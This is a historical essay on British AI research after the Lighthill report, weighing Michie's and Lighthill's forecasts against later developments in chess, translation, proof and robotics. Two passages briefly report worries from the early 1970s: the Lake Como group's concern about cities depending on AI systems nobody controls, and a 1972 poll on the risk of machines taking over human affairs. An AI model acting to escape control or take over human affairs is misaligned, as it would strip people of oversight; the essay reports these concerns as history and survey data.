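The February date seems to conflict with the usual dates for Freddy II, which Williams and colleagues give as 1973 to 1976. They can both be right if February refers to the funding and the later dates refer to the machine. Ambler and colleagues thanked the SRC for its support and noted that they had done the work in the "now defunct" Department of Machine Intelligence. Photographs in the University of Edinburgh's archive show the robot in the new Department of Artificial Intelligence in late 1974. Most likely, the SRC decided in February not to continue the project, the team finished the assembly program with money it already had, and the robot stayed in Edinburgh afterwards.

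### Edinburgh's own quarrels

Michie blamed Lighthill for what followed. He pointed to the range of work then going on in Edinburgh and asked, "Where was the sickness?" Jim Howe, who took over Gregory's research group in 1970, points to discord among the founders. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) that they had disagreed from the outset about the nature and aims of AI research, and that relations between them grew steadily worse. After Gregory left, the university gave each research group departmental status within a School of Artificial Intelligence, under a steering committee, but this did not reduce the tension. The SRC knew about the discord, and Howe presents Lighthill's survey as its response.

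The university then appointed a committee under Norman Feather, which in 1974 recommended keeping AI research but scrapping the School. Most of the work went into a single Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer, whose field was automated reasoning. Michie got a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit, which closed in 1977 according to Tate's *AI & Robotics @ Edinburgh* (2022). Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex.

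Howe was personally involved, since he succeeded Meltzer as head of the new department and ran it until 1996. But the outcome fits his account. Longuet-Higgins studied the mind with computer models, which was the category C work that Lighthill wanted to protect, and he had largely agreed with the report. If Lighthill's categories alone had decided the outcome, Longuet-Higgins's group should have been the safest in Edinburgh. Instead, both main antagonists lost their departments. A 2025 IEEE Spectrum article was titled "Freddy the Robot Was the Fall Guy for British AI", which seems apt because much of the trouble had little to do with the robot.

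The damage spread beyond Edinburgh, which the quarrels cannot explain. Howe himself says that the report caused a massive, decade-long loss of confidence in AI among British academics and, to a lesser extent, American ones. This was Britain's "AI winter", a period of reduced interest in AI research and less funding for it. The United States had already seen a separate setback in 1966, when it stopped supporting machine translation on the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. Michie thought that decision had been handled better because the committee behind it knew the subject.

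### What survived

Britain had only two main centres of AI research before the report, Edinburgh and Sussex, and both continued after it. Popular histories often say that government support for AI ended in all but two or three British universities, which is roughly true of where research remained but suggests that many departments closed. According to the overview in the online edition of the *Lighthill Report*, AI research went on, though nobody started another major programme for nearly ten years.

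The loss is clearest in staff numbers at Edinburgh, where the Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff by 1979. Michie wrote of a "mass exodus" and said that most of the AI scientists who lost their positions found new ones overseas. The group behind the assembly program only partly fits this account. Barrow had joined the Stanford Research Institute by the time the 1975 paper appeared, and Chris Brown went to the University of Rochester in New York State. But Ambler and Popplestone stayed to develop RAPT, and Rod Burstall moved to Edinburgh's computer science department in 1979.

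Those who remained did some of the department's most influential work. David Warren and his colleagues wrote a compiler for Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine deduces the answers. They wrote it for the DECsystem-10, the American computer that Edinburgh had been pressing the SRC to buy before the report. Alan Bundy's group built MECHO, a program that solved school mechanics problems written in English and used general knowledge about problem solving to limit its search. In 1977 Geoffrey Hinton, later a leading figure in neural networks, completed an Edinburgh doctorate on vision under Longuet-Higgins.

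### Alvey and the Turing Institute

The recovery in funding began with a meeting on "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" in September 1982. The following year the government launched the Alvey programme, which paid for joint projects between companies and universities. The programme was Britain's response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large effort to build computers suited to AI. Japan had based its plans on Prolog, and Howe credits the version developed at Edinburgh, in a department that had barely survived the 1970s, with a strong influence on those plans.

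Edinburgh's department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. It also set up an institute for applied AI, which over its first ten years employed about twenty technical staff, turned over just under £1 million a year and broke even. Nationally, Alvey's official reviewer estimated that the programme had added 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI research. Lam quoted this figure with some impatience, because it measured the resources for research rather than the results.

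Michie thought that Alvey was still under Lighthill's influence. He wrote that its officials had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", which let them pay for useful software without appearing to revive category B. Machine learning fitted under the new name less easily than planning and logic programming did.

Michie himself now worked on machine learning. In 1983 he co-founded the Turing Institute, an independent research organisation in Glasgow. Its researchers had a robot system called Freddy 3, whose two arms worked together to assemble a circuit board. They wanted robots to learn new tasks by experiment instead of following detailed instructions. A newspaper described the project in January 1988 under the headline *Intelligent robots*.

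Michie was mainly interested in deriving rules from examples. Companies at the time usually built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge in a narrow field, by interviewing the specialist. Michie argued that any psychologist could have warned them against this, because people lose the ability to describe a skill as it becomes automatic. A good typist, for example, can type the alphabet in seconds but needs several minutes to fill in the letters on a diagram of the keyboard. He recommended recording the specialist's decisions and having a program infer the rules behind them. According to Michie, a company called Brainware had used this method to build the largest expert system then in existence, with more than 30,000 rules, for Siemens.

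This was inductive generalisation, the ability that in 1973 he had called the least understood of all, and it was now in commercial use. It is also his best example of psychology helping engineers, which Lighthill had thought a distraction. But the programs still worked in one narrow field at a time, much as Lighthill had expected of successful programs.

### Could the report have made itself true?

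Lam argued that funding cuts in Britain could not explain why some parts of the field had failed to flourish by 1990, because AI research went on all over the world. Michie conceded that cutting funds in Britain might not have harmed the subject in America or Japan, although he added that Britain had done a substantial share of the best work in 1973. He asked what comfort this was to British researchers. Lighthill had meant his advice to make British AI healthier, but it drove away trained people in whom the country had invested for ten years.

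Lam and Michie were answering different questions. Lam was right that Lighthill's scientific forecasts should be judged by results from every country. But even if the forecasts were good, Lighthill's advice was bad for Britain, as Michie argued, since the British government was paying to rebuild the field ten years later. Lighthill's prediction that category B would lose its prestige and then its funding also helped to cause that loss, at least in Britain.

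## How the forecasts of Michie and Lighthill turned out

Lighthill's forecasts ran to about 1997. Michie made most of his predictions in the *Nature* article of February 1973, where he was cautious about dates. He wrote that nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting the speed of progress, and he reported other people's guesses about human-level machines without adding his own.

### What Michie expected

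Michie's boldest technical forecast was about the Integrated Cognitive System, a laboratory milestone he had proposed two years earlier. To reach it, a single system had to build an internal model of its surroundings, use the model to plan, and observe its surroundings as it acted so that it could switch between branches of the plan. It had to recover when a step failed and cope with complicated, untidy surroundings. It also had to accept new goals, work out its own approach to them, and revise and extend its model by induction from its record of successes and failures.

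Michie reported that each of these seven abilities already existed in some experimental system, and that a few systems had most of them. STRIPS, at the Stanford Research Institute, planned how a robot should push boxes between rooms without leaving a wedge in the same room as a box. It could repair a plan that had gone wrong, and it stored successful plans to reuse parts of them. Michie thought complete systems of the most primitive kind were "not very far off". He left open how long it would take to get from there to near-human performance.

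A rover would need all seven abilities to explore Mars by itself and to assemble and use instruments there. NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences were both considering such vehicles. Michie wrote that a ten-year programme of machine intelligence research would have to come first, because nobody could program in advance a solution to every problem the rover might meet on unknown ground.

Michie's social forecasts came from a meeting he organised at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972. Powell (2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*. Nine of the ten men who took part came from AI and computing. The tenth, Lord Balfour of Burleigh of the Bank of Scotland, attended as a "lay assessor". The group expected ordinary engineering to connect the computers that ran a city's electricity, traffic, police and banks. Methods from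 AI might later let these networks plan and decide for themselves, and city dwellers could come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. Among other remedies, Michie suggested audits of computer programs and research on programs that could understand other programs. In unpublished notes, the group listed two more dangers: help for "political megalomaniacs" and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

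Michie also listed benefits: intelligent factories might bring back the variety of a craftsman's work, and computers might help ordinary people publish their own writing or build their own houses. Powell notes that Michie's plans of April 1971 had covered only the dangers. She suggests that he added the benefits because Lighthill's report threatened his funding. The timing fits, but this is still a guess. The meeting ended with a signed statement that contained no commitments, and Michie's attempts to arrange a second meeting in 1974, 1975 and 1976 failed.

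### The poll of 1972

Michie gave the Lake Como group a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. His *Nature* article reports answers to the same survey from 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. It shows the answers only as a graph, but Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, tabulated them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, gives the percentages. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% answered within 20 years, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

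No such system existed in 1992, so the 27% who had expected one by then were wrong. The middle group's forecast was for 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could discuss almost anything but still made elementary mistakes. By December 2026 the best programs were better than most adults at mathematics and programming, but no machine could do everything an adult can, including housework. The 42% who gave the longest forecast were therefore the most accurate, and the middle group was not wrong by much.

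This is a better record than early AI's reputation suggests. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that the median answer was fifty years, while almost all later surveys gave thirty to forty. Respondents apparently had only five options, so some who meant thirty-five years may have ticked fifty.

Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but finds that the best-known predictions are often exaggerated when people repeat them. Some were wild even in their original form. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good, a friend of Michie's from Bletchley Park, guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Lighthill consulted Good and may have had him in mind when he complained of respected scientists who expected superhuman machines by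 2000. McCarthy was vaguer, and in 1972 thought human-level AI might take anywhere from five to five hundred years.

The poll also included a question about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents expected success in AI to enhance human intellectual and cultural life. Neither question is settled yet.

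### The score

A forecast can be right about what will happen and wrong about when or how, so the table scores these separately.

| Forecast | Direction | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie: complete Integrated Cognitive Systems "not very far off" | Right | Decades too early | Mostly learned, not hand-written |
| Michie: a program beats David Levy at chess by August 1978 | Right | Eleven years too early | Mostly fast search |
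| Michie: a Mars rover needs all seven abilities | Only partly right | First working rover in 1997 | People on Earth still set the goals |
| Michie: cities may depend on systems nobody fully understands | Right | None given | Mostly ordinary software |
| Lighthill: AI splits into separate subjects | Right at first, later reversed | Right for 1997 | Shared learning methods reversed it |
| Lighthill: handwriting "completely out of reach" | Wrong | Machines read cheques by 1997 | Learning from examples |
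| Lighthill: poor prospects for machine translation | Wrong | Roughly right for 1997 | Learning from translated text |
| Lighthill: the combinatorial explosion blocks general theorem proving | Wrong | Mostly right for 1997 | Search, then learning |
| Lighthill: no general learning systems before 2000 | Right | Right | Wrong about the lasting obstacle |

### Chess

Michie's chess forecast has the clearest result because he bet money on it. In August 1968, at a party during one of his Edinburgh conferences, McCarthy lost a game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that it would not. Michie took half of the bet against Levy, according to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982).

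In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls that he was earning £895 a year at the time. Seymour Papert of MIT and the chess programmer Ed Kozdrowicki later joined the bet for £250 each. Lighthill's report had evidently not shaken Michie's confidence, because in about 1974 he telephoned to raise his share from £250 to £500, which brought the total to £1,250. He also made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program that Michie had helped to develop.

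Levy wrote that no program was good enough to be worth a formal match until 1977, as quoted in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He played the deciding match in Toronto in August and September 1978 against CHESS 4.7, which ran on a large mainframe. He drew the first game, won the next two and lost the fourth. The Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives the final score as 3.5–1.5. Michie, McCarthy and Papert paid promptly, according to a letter from Levy reproduced in the Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy*. Levy finally lost a match to a program in 1989, when Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

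Lighthill had also consulted Levy, whose name is on the list in Lighthill and colleagues. Levy had bet money on the question and may have influenced Lighthill's statement that masters easily beat the programs, though the statement was true.

Lighthill had recommended chess as a way to judge between his own view and the more exciting predictions, and had noted that computer manufacturers wanted a spectacular win. IBM got one in May 1997, at the very end of the twenty-five years his forecast covered, when Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½. Deep Blue's method fit Lighthill's view better than its victory did. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, and it scored them with a formula its engineers had built with help from grandmasters. Lighthill had described the programs of 1972 in the same way, with people supplying the judgement and the machine supplying the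 speed.

That defence failed in 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, without human games or advice. It played against itself on thousands of specialised processors and used the results to train a neural network that judged positions and suggested moves. Within hours it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, although it examined only about a thousandth as many positions a second. It had acquired its own heuristics, which both Michie and Sutherland had said in 1973 no program could yet do.

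### Reading, translation and proof

Lighthill was judging the methods of 1972 when he made his remark about handwriting, but it became outdated within the twenty-five years his forecast covered. By 1997 American banks were using a neural network from Bell Labs to read the handwritten amounts on cheques. Its designers had trained it on many thousands of labelled characters instead of writing rules for each shape.

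Speech recognition shows more clearly where Lighthill's reasoning went wrong. He had expected programs that learned from many speakers to recognise only about ten words, but Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which went on sale in 1997, took dictation from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Programs of this type modelled speech as a chain of short sounds in which the likelihood of each sound depended only on the one before it. Lighthill had counted the combinations correctly, but a program does not always have to examine them all. With ten candidates for each of twelve sounds, there are a million million possible chains. The program only has to remember the best chain ending in each candidate, and extending those ten chains sound by sound to the twelfth takes about 1,100 comparisons.

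Michie and Lighthill agreed that a translation program would need to know about the world. Michie borrowed an example from Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first case and the women in the second, and a translator into French has to choose a gender for the pronoun. Michie concluded that only systems with such knowledge could solve translation, while Lighthill thought commercial machine translation had a poor future.

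In 1997 he still looked right, because translation programs made crude mistakes. About twenty years later, neural networks trained on enormous collections of translated text had made machine translation good enough for everyday use. By 2020 language models could also resolve the ambiguity in about nine in ten test sentences modelled on Winograd's, even though no programmer had written down the relevant facts about councils and revolutions for them.

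Lighthill had said that the combinatorial explosion defeated general methods of proving theorems, and he expected progress to come from "far more detailed observation of how mathematicians actually prove theorems". In 1996, within the period his forecast covered, William McCune's general-purpose program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. This was the one notable success of a general-purpose program in that period, but it concerned only a few short equations, so it did little to contradict his forecast.

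The forecast no longer holds. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Lighthill was partly right about how success would come, because language models learn from a vast amount of human-written mathematics. But he expected it to come from specialised tools, and Claude also writes programs and translates.

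Lighthill was right about one application that Michie hoped for, programs that would teach a large subject in ordinary conversation. He thought the 1970s were the wrong decade even to begin research on them, and they became practical only with the language models of the 2020s.

### One subject or several?

For about forty years, AI developed much as Lighthill had predicted. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher quoted by Muehlhauser, wrote that the field turned from general problem solvers to expert programs during the 1970s. One expert program, R1, configured customers' orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Speech, vision and translation each developed their own methods. The field never split completely, however, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook still taught AI as one subject.

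After 2012, neural networks brought the parts of AI back together. The transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017, now handles text, images, speech and robot control. A researcher can move between these areas much more easily than in 1997. Lighthill's forecast of a split held for the period he chose, but it no longer supports his argument against treating AI as a single field.

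### Robots and cities

Michie's forecast of "not very far off" proved too optimistic. In 2005 a Stanford car called Stanley drove 132 miles through the Nevada desert without a driver. It built a model of the ground, planned its path and updated its criteria for recognizing safe surfaces as it went. These abilities cover most of Michie's list, but Stanley could only drive. By 2026 programs based on language models could accept new goals, plan, check their results and recover from errors. They had learned these skills largely from examples and from trial and error in training. They come closest to the full list when they work with files and software.

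Surroundings like the walk to the tobacconist have been harder for machines. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. They are impressive evidence for Michie's fifth ability, but a taxi is built for one job. Progress on the general-purpose robot discussed in the 1973 debate has been slower. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot with a learned control system that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not part of its training. It did not always succeed, and a few household chores are a small part of what people do with their hands. Lighthill was wrong to call the general-purpose robot a "mirage", since a robot can now do some work in a stranger's kitchen, but he was right that hand-eye coordination would hold robots back for a long time.

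Mars rovers have needed less intelligence than Michie thought. He treated the rover as a machine that had to be self-sufficient, but NASA left the hardest tasks to people on Earth. Sojourner, the first rover to operate on Mars, landed in July 1997 and followed daily instructions from Earth, with simple routines for avoiding obstacles. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has done most of its driving with its own navigation system, but people still choose its scientific goals.

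Both men had high hopes for automatic assembly in factories. Computer-controlled tools and 3D printers can now make single items to order, as Michie hoped, but people still do much assembly by hand. In 2018 Elon Musk admitted that Tesla had automated its car production too much.

The warning about cities has proved the most accurate, although ordinary software has caused most of the disruption. In July 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Powell considers the Lake Como group quite accurate about the risks, including international competition and incomprehensible programs. She does not attribute this to their technical expertise, because the harms came through neural networks, which they had not considered.

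### Who was right about method?

Lighthill was right that faster computers alone would not beat the combinatorial explosion. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704 of the 1950s. With ten options at each step, a program that tries every sequence can search only six steps further ahead on the faster machine.

Lighthill wrongly assumed that people would always have to supply the knowledge that makes search unnecessary. To train a neural network, a computer gives it an example, measures the error in its answer, and slightly adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the directions that reduce the error. It then repeats this with a huge number of other examples. It never lists the possible combinations of those numbers, so the combinatorial explosion does not simply use up any extra data and computing power.

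This supports Michie's view that inductive generalisation was central to intelligence. It gives less support to the research he described in 1973, which relied mostly on logic, explicit descriptions and rules that people wrote. He had worked on something closer to the modern approach at the start of his career in AI, in the early 1960s, when he built MENACE, a set of about three hundred matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads for the possible moves. After each game, Michie added or removed beads according to whether it had gone well.

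Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a better forecast about method than Michie or Lighthill. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer whose individual components had no simple, describable function. His description fits modern neural networks well, although they run on digital computers.

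It also points to a problem for Michie's science of intelligence. He argued that a theory of an intelligent ability no longer differed meaningfully from an algorithm for carrying it out, together with any useful theorems about the algorithm. The algorithm that trains a neural network fits in a few pages. The trained network is also an algorithm, but it consists of billions of numbers, and researchers can so far explain only parts of what it does.
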